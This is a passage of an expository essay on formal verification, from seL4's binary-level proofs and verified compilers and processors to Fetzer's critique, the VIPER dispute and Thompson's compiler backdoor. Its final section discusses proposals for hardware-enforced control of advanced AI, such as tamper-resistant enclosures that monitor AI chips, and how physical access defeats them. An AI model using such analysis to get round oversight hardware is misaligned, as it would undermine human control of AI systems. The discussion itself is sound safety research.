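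The averaging function has no such inputs. If GCC had instead used `asr`, a shift that copies the top bit, the solver would have found a difference at i = 2^31 and j = 0. For those inputs, the C code returns 2^30 and the machine code would return 2^31 + 2^30.

Loops need more work because a solver can't handle an unlimited number of repetitions. If a loop runs at most four times, the solver first proves that limit, and the tool then compares the passes one by one. For longer loops, the tool looks for a point in each version where the variables correspond, then proves that if they correspond on one pass, they also correspond on the next. The first plausible correspondence worked for 33 of the kernel's 43 loops, but one loop took 84 attempts.

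The solver may also use facts from the C proof, for example that the kernel never follows a null pointer. GCC relies on such facts when it optimises, so without them the comparison could fail on correct code.

The tool compares one function at a time, which can cause false alarms. In a later version of the kernel, the check failed on a function that would have used an uninitialised variable if called with zero interrupts, but its only caller always passed at least 32.

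| | GCC `-O1` | GCC `-O2` |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Tool gave up | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At `-O1`, 21 of the 26 missing functions control hardware directly, and the C proof leaves them out too. The other five were three start-up functions with nested loops and two optional fast-path functions. Most of the failures at `-O2` occurred because GCC had rearranged loops too much for the tool to match them, so they don't point to compiler bugs. `-O2` was the kernel's standard setting, so users who wanted the complete binary proof had to accept system calls that were 15% to 20% slower.

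The team found no compiler bugs, but it found places where the proof's model of C differed from GCC's. The model gave every enumeration type 32 bits, while GCC used the smallest size that fitted, which left unused bytes in many structures. The developers changed the types in the source code. GCC also assumes that a program never uses one address for two incompatible types at once, which the existing proof had not established. The team added this condition with almost no changes to the old proof. None of the mismatches was serious, but a proof about C code alone could not have revealed them.

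### Supported architectures and remaining trust

Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it. This had been difficult because the number of possible states the solvers must handle grows exponentially with word size. Neither 64-bit Arm nor x86 has a binary proof. In 2022, Proofcraft listed a binary proof for 64-bit Arm among the projects that still needed funding. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes new work, funded by the foundation, to strengthen and generalise the tools.

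The trusted computing base now includes the solvers and some conversion code, such as the unproved step that turns decompiled functions into graphs, instead of the compiler and linker. *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised C* describes unfinished work on repeating the solvers' reasoning inside Isabelle/HOL, which would reduce how much of this software must be trusted.

The kernel's assembly and boot code are also outside the proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers audited such code for version 17.0.0, which contains security-relevant changes. Anthropic had reported some of the issues fixed in that release.

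### Why seL4 does not rely on CompCert

Around 2012, seL4's developers tried compiling the kernel with CompCert, which already had a proof. The resulting code ran more slowly than GCC's, but Heiser's main objection, which Monniaux and Boulmé quote, is that the two proofs don't fit together. seL4's proof is in Isabelle and CompCert's is in Coq, which uses a different logic, and nobody has shown that the two proofs use the same semantics for C.

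The difference matters most where a kernel has to break the rules of C. An ordinary program gets memory from C's allocation functions. seL4 is itself the allocator, so it takes raw memory and treats it as a new object, which the C standard strictly doesn't allow. CompCert's theorem doesn't apply to programs with undefined behaviour, so it might not cover seL4, even though CompCert would probably compile the kernel correctly.

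Translation validation starts from the same mathematical object that the kernel proof uses. Neither this object nor GCC has to follow the C standard, as long as the binary GCC produces for this one program matches the object.

Developers must repeat the check for every build, and it can break when the compiler changes. Sewell and colleagues switched GCC versions a few times and had to adjust their stack analysis each time. CompCert's proof, by contrast, covers every program at once. Heiser's choice seems right for a kernel of 10,000 lines with a large existing proof in Isabelle, but a new project could avoid the mismatch by proving its programs against CompCert's own model of C.

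Language models may make translation validation more flexible. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, in which a model writes a proof that an LLVM optimisation is correct and the proof assistant Lean checks it. Trivet validates some optimisations that Alive2, the leading solver-based tool, cannot practically validate, and it can prove a result for all integer widths at once. So far it handles code without loops and a restricted class of loops.

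### Compilers proved down to machine code

CompCert's proof stops before the assembler. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, offers a tool, Valex, that compares the finished binary with CompCert's output on certain architectures. CompCertELF, a research extension from 2020, adds a verified assembler and produces object files for 32-bit x86, but it isn't part of the official version of CompCert.

CakeML avoids the problem by generating bytes directly. It is a compiler for a language of the same name, a dialect of Standard ML, and its proof in HOL4 runs from the text of the program to machine code. The theorem also allows for limited memory:

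The machine code produces the same output as the source program, or produces the beginning of that output and then stops because it runs out of memory.

CakeML's developers also avoided a weakness in CompCert. CompCert runs as an OCaml program, so its users have to trust both the tool that translates Coq into OCaml and the OCaml compiler. CakeML's compiler is written in CakeML, so the developers could compile it with itself inside HOL4, producing a compiler binary that the theorem covers.

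### Testing descriptions of the ISA

Every proof about machine code depends on a description of what the instructions do. The description used for seL4 on Arm began in 2000 as part of a hardware project. Anthony Fox described version 3 of the Arm ISA in HOL4 and proved that a processor design, the ARM6, implements it. As Sewell and colleagues report, the Cambridge group later extended the description to versions 4 to 7, including every instruction and operating mode, but no proof connects it to the newer processors. Fox and Myreen instead tested it extensively against several real chips.

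Arm also turned its manuals into a machine-readable specification, which it published in 2017. Its engineers already had large test suites for checking whether new processors follow the architecture, so they ran those tests on the specification. When a test failed, they fixed either the specification or the test, whichever was wrong.

Sail, a language from Cambridge and its partners, lets people write an ISA description once and generate both an emulator and definitions for several proof assistants. Researchers translated Arm's specification into Sail automatically and wrote a RISC-V description by hand. RISC-V International has since adopted the latter as its official formal model. The emulators generated from both descriptions can boot Linux, which exercises many instructions and privileged features in realistic combinations.

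Such tests can't show that a description is right for every input. They also reveal little about the choices an ISA leaves open. If the ISA allows two results and every tested chip gives the first, a description that permits only the first will pass, and a proof based on that description could fail to hold for a future chip.

Devices such as network cards have a similar problem, because their drivers depend on datasheets that are often incomplete or wrong. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney described how his group avoids datasheets by extracting proved device specifications from the Verilog code of Serengeti, its own open-source RISC-V chip design. The group then uses these specifications to verify the drivers.

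### Machines with proofs from software to hardware

Testing would be unnecessary if a proof showed that the processor implements the description. Researchers have done this for several small computers, mostly of their own design:

| Project | Software | Processor | Lowest layer proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI stack, 1989 | small programs in a simple language | FM8502, later FM9001 | logic gates |
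| Verisoft, 2003–2010 | compiler, kernel and operating system | VAMP | hardware design |
| CakeML on Silver, 2019 | text tools and the CakeML compiler | Silver | Verilog |
| Light-bulb controller, 2021 | network driver and controller | four-stage RISC-V | Kami hardware design |
| Cryptographic server, 2024 | network server with authentication | none | RISC-V machine code |
| Knox, 2022, and Parfait, 2024 | security devices | small embedded processors | Verilog |

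Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI), of Austin, Texas, built the first such stack. Its staff verified a compiler, an assembler and a processor in the same prover, so each layer's proof could rely on the machine that the layer below was proved to implement. They later moved the stack to the FM9001, a 32-bit processor manufactured by LSI Logic and verified down to a list of gates and wires. The company's best-known application was a program that plays the game Nim. CLI's operating-system kernel, KIT, which was only a few hundred lines of assembly, was never part of the stack because it ran on a different machine.

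The German project Verisoft attempted something closer to a normal computer. Its VAMP processor had caches and a floating-point unit and could execute instructions out of order, making it more advanced than most later verified processors. The team also wrote and verified a compiler for a simplified language with C-like syntax. Sewell and colleagues credit Verisoft with showing that a theorem can extend from source code to the binary, but note that it did not aim for practical qualities such as performance.

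### CakeML on the Silver processor

Lööw, Kumar and colleagues connected CakeML to hardware in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019). They designed Silver, a simple 32-bit processor that handles one instruction at a time, and described it as a function in HOL4. A tool translated the function into Verilog and proved that the two behave identically.

One of their example programs counts the words in a text. In plain words, the final theorem is:

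If the memory initially holds the compiled program and the text, then after some number of clock cycles the Verilog design has produced the right count, unless the program ran out of memory.

The team also proved the short routines that handle input and output correct, because there is no operating system. They then ran the CakeML compiler itself on Silver. The compiler is much larger than any program in the CLI stack, but it needed no new proof about the processor because Silver's theorem covers every program.

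People still have to trust the formal description of Verilog, the tools that turn Verilog into a circuit, and HOL4. The team ran Silver on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. An ordinary Arm processor on the same board loaded Silver's memory and passed data in and out. The theorem assumes that all this equipment works as the model describes.

### How intermediate specifications drop out

*Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a light-bulb controller that shows what researchers gain by joining proofs. The controller receives network packets and switches a light on or off. Its software is written in Bedrock2, a C-like language whose compiler Conoly and colleagues later proved to preserve constant-time behaviour. Its processor is written in Kami, a hardware language embedded in Coq.

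Let a trace be the sequence of the machine's inputs and outputs. The team proved three separate results:

- Every trace of the source program is acceptable, which means that the light changes only as valid packets command and that the controller ignores invalid ones.
- Every trace of the compiled binary, according to a formal description of RISC-V, is also a trace that the source program allows.
- Every trace of the Kami processor is also a trace that the description of RISC-V allows.

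Together they give a chain:

traces(processor) ⊆ traces(RISC-V) ⊆ traces(source) ⊆ acceptable traces.

The final theorem is that every trace of the processor is acceptable. It depends only on the definitions of the processor and of an acceptable trace, so nobody has to check the descriptions of RISC-V and Bedrock2 used in between.

Suppose the description of RISC-V mistakenly swapped addition and subtraction. The compiler's proof would succeed only if the compiler swapped them too, and the processor's proof only if the circuit did. If both did, the processor couldn't run ordinary RISC-V programs, but the light bulb would still work. If only one did, one of the proofs would fail and reveal the mistake.

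Joining two proofs works only if both use exactly the same description. seL4's proof and CompCert's use different ones, so joining them would leave a gap.

The connection forced the team to account for the processor keeping its own copy of the program's instructions, which it doesn't update when software writes to memory. A compiler writer could easily overlook this. In a simple description of RISC-V, a program can overwrite an instruction and immediately run the new one, but this processor would run the old one. The team's description therefore keeps a list of addresses that are safe to execute and removes an address when the program writes to it. The compiler's proof has to show that compiled programs never execute a removed address. Granite's team met a similar problem when its processor proof exposed an omission in the timing contract.

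The theorem rules out wrong actions but doesn't guarantee that the controller ever acts, so a processor that froze would satisfy it. Anyone relying on it also has to trust Coq, the definition of an acceptable trace, and the tools that turn the Kami design into a circuit.

### A cryptographic server

*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (2024), by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, covers more demanding software, a server with no operating system that accepts authenticated network messages and flips one bit, which could control a garage door. The programmers used several languages and proof methods, including one that generates elliptic-curve arithmetic automatically, and connected them all in Coq.

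The final theorem relates network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves to machine code. Unlike the light-bulb theorem, it shows that the server finishes processing each message, and it gives a fixed limit on memory use. It stops at the RISC-V description, so the ISA is again part of the TCB. The proof written by AI agents for Signal's machine code in November 2026 stops at the same layer on Arm but covers far more code.

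### Small security devices

Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich developed a series of small devices for handling secrets, with proofs that cover timing leaks as well as outputs.

Notary (2019) is a device for approving transactions such as bank transfers. It runs one program at a time on a separate chip and resets the chip before the next program starts. The researchers found that the reset signal alone doesn't clear all of a processor's internal state, so they wrote start-up code that clears the rest. They proved from the processor's Verilog that its state after this code runs doesn't depend on anything the previous program did.

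Knox (2022) proves that an entire device reveals no more than its specification allows. It requires a proof that some emulator without the device's secrets can reproduce the real device's output signals exactly, in every clock cycle. The emulator can only call the operations in the specification, such as "give me the current one-time password", and see their results. An attacker who watches the signals therefore learns nothing that the specification wouldn't have revealed.

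The researchers used Knox on a token that generates one-time login passwords. The token consists of 2,950 lines of Verilog and 360 lines of C and assembly. Its specification is 10 lines long, excluding the standard password algorithm.

Knox analyses the software and circuit together, which becomes impractical for long calculations such as digital signatures. Parfait (2024) divides the proof into levels, so its users can verify the program at a higher level and compile it to assembly with CompCert. One of the devices verified with Parfait signs certificates on Ibex, a processor core from the OpenTitan project. The device has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, and the proof shows that it leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows.

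Knox and Parfait require trusting more proof software than the light bulb does, because their proofs use solvers and several tools instead of a single proof assistant. The processor part also has to be checked for each program. *Granite* objects that this approach gives designers no general way to build and verify hardware and software components separately.

### From Verilog to a chip

Verilog usually describes hardware at register-transfer level (RTL), and several more steps turn that description into a chip:

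| Step | What happens | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | software converts RTL into logic gates | equivalence checking against the RTL |
| Layout | software places the gates and draws the wires | comparison of the drawing with the gates; calculation of signal delays |
| Fabrication | a factory produces the chip | electrical tests on each chip |

Equivalence checking is translation validation for hardware. Suppose the RTL contains a selector that outputs a if s is 1 and b if s is 0:

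(s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b)

Synthesis might build it from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1:

NAND(NAND(s, a), NAND(NOT s, b))

The checker joins both outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when they differ, and uses a solver to check whether any input makes the gate output 1. None of the eight combinations of s, a and b does.

A processor has too many inputs and stored bits to compare at once, so the checker matches each storage element in the RTL with one in the gates and compares only the logic between storage elements. This makes the problem manageable, and chip companies use such tools routinely. Checking gets much harder if synthesis moves logic across storage elements to make the chip faster, because the elements no longer match one to one.

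The checkers are large programs that have not themselves been proved correct. Donaldson reports that random testing found bugs in major commercial checkers that compare C-like designs with RTL, including some bugs that made the checkers accept wrong results.

Lööw's synthesis tool Lutsig (2021) translates a subset of Verilog into a list of basic FPGA components, with a proof in HOL4 that the result behaves like the source. The FPGA maker's software still has to place and connect those components. The FM9001 proof had reached a similar level 30 years earlier because the chip's designers described it at the level of gates and proved that description correct. That approach would be impractical for a modern processor with billions of transistors.

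Equivalence checking stops at ideal gates, which always output exactly 0 or 1, whereas real gates output voltages that take time to settle. Engineers calculate whether every signal arrives before the end of a clock cycle, but these calculations rely on measured models of transistors and on limits for temperature and voltage. Comparing the layout with the gates also can't detect a flaw that occurs in only one manufactured chip.

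### What chip companies prove

Commercial processors have features that most of these small machines lack, such as several cores, virtual memory and hundreds or thousands of instructions. Companies therefore verify the parts where errors would do the most damage or where proof methods work best. Intel has verified arithmetic circuits and the Core i7's execution cluster. After the Pentium error, AMD commissioned a proof that the division routine in its K5 processor always rounds correctly.

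Arm checks more of the processor, but usually not completely. Reid and colleagues described the method in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (2016). They translate Arm's specification into Verilog, place it beside the processor design and use an automatic tool to look for an instruction that gives different results in the two. The tool starts from a reset and explores all instruction sequences up to a certain length, so it can miss errors that take longer to appear. By 2016, Arm had applied the method to eight processors, from simple microcontrollers to out-of-order designs, and found bugs in each that would have been hard to find with ordinary simulation.

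A more complete result came in 2025 for CHERIoT-Ibex, a version of the Ibex core with hardware memory protection. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues translated its official Sail description into SystemVerilog and used commercial verification tools to compare it with the design. They proved that the processor always sends the same sequence of reads and writes to memory as the description does, and that it never gets stuck. Unlike Silver, this processor was not designed for a proof, but it is still a small core for embedded devices. Its theorem is also separate from any proof about software, so anyone combining it with one has to trust that the Sail description means the same thing in both.

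## Can a chain of proof ever reach the physical machine?

A proof can cover every layer that people have described mathematically, from source code down to logic gates, but it can't show that a particular chip matches its description, because that takes measurement and testing. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that this gap makes program verification impossible. Most of the computer scientists who replied accepted the gap but rejected his conclusion.

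### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A program, in his sense, is something physical in a computer that causes other physical events. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee what a program will do when a computer runs it.
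2. A running program is a physical process.
3. A proof shows only what follows from its premises.
4. People can learn whether a physical process fits those premises only by observing it, and observation never gives certainty.
5. So no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a computer runs it.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article on the dispute, Barwise reports that Fetzer also concluded that people have little to gain and much to lose by seeking such guarantees.

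Steps 2 to 4 are sound. Rowhammer and defective processors are cases where the machine violates a proof's assumptions. Step 1 is weaker, because it depends on what "guarantee" means. Fetzer had in mind claims like Tony Hoare's. Hoare, a founder of the field, wrote in 1969 that one could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text alone.

Barwise also quoted Hoare's sentence, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to say that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that these words are ambiguous. Hoare's claim is false if the environment is a physical computer. If the environment is a mathematical model of a computer, the claim is true, but only as useful as the model is accurate.

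### Replies to Fetzer

The theorems in modern verification projects use the second meaning. They are conditional and do not cover physics outside the model, so Fetzer's argument gives no reason to doubt them.

His further conclusion would also rule out too much. Bevier, Smith and Young pointed out that a physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function AND, but they added that anyone who denies a useful relation between the two must give up physical science as well. Dudley's example was a satellite, whose orbit people can predict very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the argument works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary.

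Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a counterexample to the claim that verification is always impossible. If a specification allows every possible behaviour, any running program satisfies it. The proof takes one line but has no practical value, because the specification rules nothing out.

Barwise thought computers were easier to model than most physical things because people build them and know how they work. That is still reasonable for the results of instructions, which Arm and others have tested extensively against formal descriptions, but not for timing, because manufacturers don't publish how their caches and predictors work.

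### VIPER

The question led to a commercial dispute over a processor called VIPER. Britain's Ministry of Defence designed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants, and kept it simple so that people could verify it. It had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped if it detected an internal error.

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did much of the proof work. In Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she set out how far it had got:

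| Description of VIPER | What it contains | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | the effect of each instruction | serves as the specification |
| Major states | the sequence of events within each instruction | complete |
| Blocks | the arithmetic unit, decoder, memory and their connections | Cohn had derived what each instruction does, but had not compared this with the specification |
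| Gates | the circuit design | none; a designer had checked it by a special kind of simulation |

Even the completed part of the proof showed less than it seemed to. Both descriptions used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not cover its internal workings, so a design that added incorrectly would have passed. The specification also did not cover what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof based on it could show that resetting worked.

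Cohn's more general point resembles Fetzer's. A proof relates two descriptions, and nobody can prove that one of them matches the designer's intention or that the other matches the chip. In practice, she found errors in the top two descriptions that the finished chips did not have, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from other documents. She also swapped two signal names when she translated the designers' block diagram into logic, and derived plausible results before she noticed.

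Advertisements for VIPER promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. One advertisement said the proof covered the gates, a claim Cohn thought could be called false. She warned that taking such statements as assurances against design failure could be catastrophic.

Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* report that VIPER's first commercial user was threatening legal action against the ministry's licensee, Charter Technologies. The user, Teknis, was an Australian company developing railway signals. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's critical 1988 report until mid-1989. A review for NASA had also concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER. The ministry called this "a matter of interpretation of the words".

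The ministry had told Britain's parliament that it expected to use VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Three years later, it said that none of its safety-critical systems used the chip, that nobody had found an error in the design, and that legal proceedings prevented further comment (Hansard, 1991). Charter had sued the ministry, but Charter soon went into liquidation (Hansard, *charter technologies liquidation*) and the case never came to court.

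MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the affair a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". That was part of it, but customers also had a simpler complaint, which was that nobody had finished the proof and the advertisements left this out.

### Using the list of assumptions

The seL4 Foundation accepts that "there will always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world left" and says people must validate these assumptions by other means. Its published list of assumptions is a starting point. Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, wrote in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and left attackers and reviewers with everything else.

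seL4's developers still test the kernel. According to Paulson, they test code that the proof assumes to be correct and configurations that have no proof. They also test verified code, to see whether its interface is what people wanted, how fast it runs and whether it works with other software.

Testing can't replace the proof, however. An experienced driver can try a car on a dry road and guess fairly well how it will handle a hill, but a computer that works on one input may still fail on another. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Tests check the real machine on a few inputs, while a proof covers every input but only for a model of the machine, so each can find errors that the other misses.

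The list of assumptions helps only if it includes the one that fails, and Murray and van Oorschot describe a case in which users had only a general warning. When the seL4 team finished its confidentiality proof in 2012, it cautioned that a processor might contain registers the kernel never reads and therefore fails to clear. Within a month, Anna Lyons found something similar on the Arm platform that the proof covered. Arm processors keep a record, called the exclusive monitor, that helps programs update shared memory safely. seL4 didn't clear it when switching programs, so one program could use it to signal to another. The kernel never used the monitor, so the proof's hardware model left it out.

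The team then proved a confidentiality property about a much fuller description of the Arm instruction set, to check that they had missed nothing else. Fuller descriptions still contain hidden assumptions. According to Arm's manual, some instructions return an "unknown" value, which can change from moment to moment. The formal description instead uses one fixed but unspecified value, so someone could prove that such an instruction always returns the same result, which is false on real chips. Murray and van Oorschot think this mismatch is probably harmless for the isolation properties that researchers have proved, but finding it meant closely reading a 7,000-line model.

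### Fine print and side effects

Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. People who hear that a system is "proved secure" often think it can resist every attack. Even experts need time to work out what a theorem says. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

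Proofs also have side effects. Developers may change the code to make a proof possible, or restrict how people use the system so that the assumptions hold. Murray and van Oorschot ask how many of these changes stop real attacks. In some cases the benefit is unclear or comes at a cost:

- seL4's confidentiality theorem requires users to turn off device interrupts, so drivers must keep checking whether a device needs attention. This is sensible for users who need strong isolation. Someone who only wants to isolate memory may not need it, but the theorem says nothing about a system without it.
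- Researchers who analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, added a message to make their proof easier. Their theorem describes the modified protocol, which is slower to set up a connection and which nobody had deployed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the extra message also stops a real attack.
- seL4's developers added a new scheduler so that they could prove the absence of storage channels. It may have introduced timing channels, which the proof doesn't cover.

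Nobody has measured how common such cases are, and nobody has a good way to say how much a proof is still worth when one of its assumptions fails. The answer depends on which assumption it is. Spectre undermined only seL4's confidentiality theorem, whereas a flipped bit in a page table can defeat all three theorems.

### Thompson's compiler

So far the gap between proof and machine has come from mistakes and physics. Someone can also create it deliberately. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler. Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, divide the attack into four steps:

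1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. The first recognises the login program and inserts a secret password. The second recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces again.
2. The attacker compiles this source, then deletes the additions from it. Only the compiler's binary now contains them.
3. When someone compiles the login program, the result accepts the secret password.
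4. When someone compiles the clean source of the compiler, the new binary contains both pieces too.

Reading the source of either program reveals nothing wrong, and a proof about that source would still be valid. Using CompCert doesn't automatically solve the problem, because its theorem describes the compiler's source code, and an attacker could have altered the binary. Thompson warned that the same trick could work in an assembler, a loader or microcode, where it would be even harder to detect.

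David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can expose such a backdoor with the help of a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new binary with the one that the suspect compiler produces from that source.

The program from the first step and the suspect compiler contain different instructions because the second compiler generates code differently. But if the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the two programs behave identically, so they should turn the same source into the same bytes. A difference in their output suggests a backdoor, provided that compiling the same source twice normally gives the same result.

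If the bytes match, the binary corresponds to the source, and people can look for malicious code by reading the source. The method fails if both compilers contain the same backdoor. That would be difficult to arrange with compilers from unrelated developers, but users can't rule it out.

Silva and Pereira propose another check, which calculates one number from the source and another from the binary, then compares them. Each statement contributes a power of a prime number, so a missing, added or reordered statement changes the result. So far the check works only for a small C-like language without pointer arithmetic.

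Proofs about binaries also help. seL4's translation validation examines the kernel's machine code, so it would fail if GCC had inserted a backdoor into a covered function. CakeML's theorem covers the compiler's own binary. In both cases, the proof checker still runs on a computer, as a binary that some other compiler produced. Repeating the check with different software on different hardware makes successful tampering less likely, but never impossible.

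### When is a lower boundary worth its cost?

Attackers who find no bugs in a kernel can move to the layers below it and try branch predictors, microcode or memory chips, but attacks there usually require more access. An attacker can exploit a buffer overflow in a network server by sending it a packet, whereas Rowhammer generally requires the attacker's code to run on the same machine, loading forged microcode requires administrator rights, and an interposer requires someone to open the computer. A proof that forces attackers to use these methods makes their work harder, even though it doesn't stop them all.

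Murray and van Oorschot ask whether the extra proof rules out failures that would otherwise happen, which is a better test than just how deep the proof goes. Extra proof is most likely to rule out such failures when many programs depend on the layer, as with a compiler or processor, or when nobody can repair the layer later, as with a boot ROM.

Extending a proof further down brings less benefit as it nears the physical hardware. A proof about logic gates applies to every chip of a design, so it can't find the roughly one processor in a thousand with a defect that silently corrupts data. For a company worried about those defects, testing is a better use of money. Cohn expected more detailed models to reveal more of the errors that reach real products, but noted that researchers still lacked practical models of many electrical and timing effects.

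The next weak point may lie outside the computer rather than in a lower layer of it. Cohn guessed that design proofs made only a minor contribution to the safety of a whole system, which also depends on its staff and mechanical parts. Barwise thought that modelling a computer was a "piece of cake" compared with modelling its users. For a railway crossing, checking how drivers and signal operators behave could prevent more accidents than verifying the processor's gates. For a small chip that only stores keys and signs messages, the hardware is most of the system, so the case for extending the proof to lower layers is stronger.

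### When AI agents write the proof

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to write proofs. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of Rust code for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, including some experimental code that Microsoft doesn't distribute. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into mathematical functions in Lean. AI agents then prove that these functions match the published cryptographic standards, and Lean checks the proofs.

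Early in the project, the team needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent could formalise, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. Lean checks the roughly 125,000 lines of proof, so nobody has to read them. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had objected to program verification in 1979 because they thought nobody would want to read such long and boring proofs. People still have to review the specifications, which agents may not change during a proof without human approval.

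The agents do not remove the assumptions underneath:

| What users rely on | Status | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The proofs | Lean checks them | Lean's small kernel, plus two Lean tools that rely on compiled code |
| Specifications and hardware axioms, 2,827 lines | trusted | human review, official test values and proofs of expected properties |
| The Rust compiler and the translation into Lean | trusted | no proof in this project |
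| Descriptions of special processor instructions | trusted | comparison with manuals, plus tests of most of them on real processors |
| Protection against timing leaks | outside the proof | separate tests and analysis of x86-64 binaries |

Cryptographic code uses the special instructions for speed, and programmers call them through functions known as intrinsics. The team described 133 low-level operations. It wrote Rust versions of 122, mostly by following the manufacturers' pseudocode, and stated the other 11 as axioms. If a manual describes an instruction incorrectly, the proof can be wrong about the program too.

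SymCrypt's programmers wrote the Rust code in constant-time style, but Ho and colleagues prove only that it gives correct results. The compiler could therefore add a secret-dependent branch, as LLVM did to HACL*, without contradicting any theorem.

AI agents can extend proofs to lower layers, as they did with Signal's machine code. But that proof still relies on a description of the processor, as would any other proof about software for a commercial chip whose design is secret. Proofs that take less effort to produce make it practical to verify more layers, but only where someone can supply an accurate description.

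### Hardware in proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control advanced AI, and their plans also depend on the physical hardware. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a formal specification before a machine can carry it out. The hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues call for proofs that an AI system is safe relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Such a proof would cover hardware faults only if the world model included them.

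Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of what an AI does in the physical world. This is close to Fetzer's point, and it is right about absolute guarantees, though conditional guarantees could still be useful. A later proposal by Petrie, Dalrymple and others, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), relies partly on a tamper-resistant enclosure around a processor that monitors an AI chip's use. The enclosure matters because physical access can defeat a chip's security. In the memory attacks of autumn 2025, researchers with such access extracted the keys that Intel processors use to attest to their software. Engineers would have to try to break into an enclosure, rather than rely on proof, to establish whether it could withstand a government with physical access to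 the chip.
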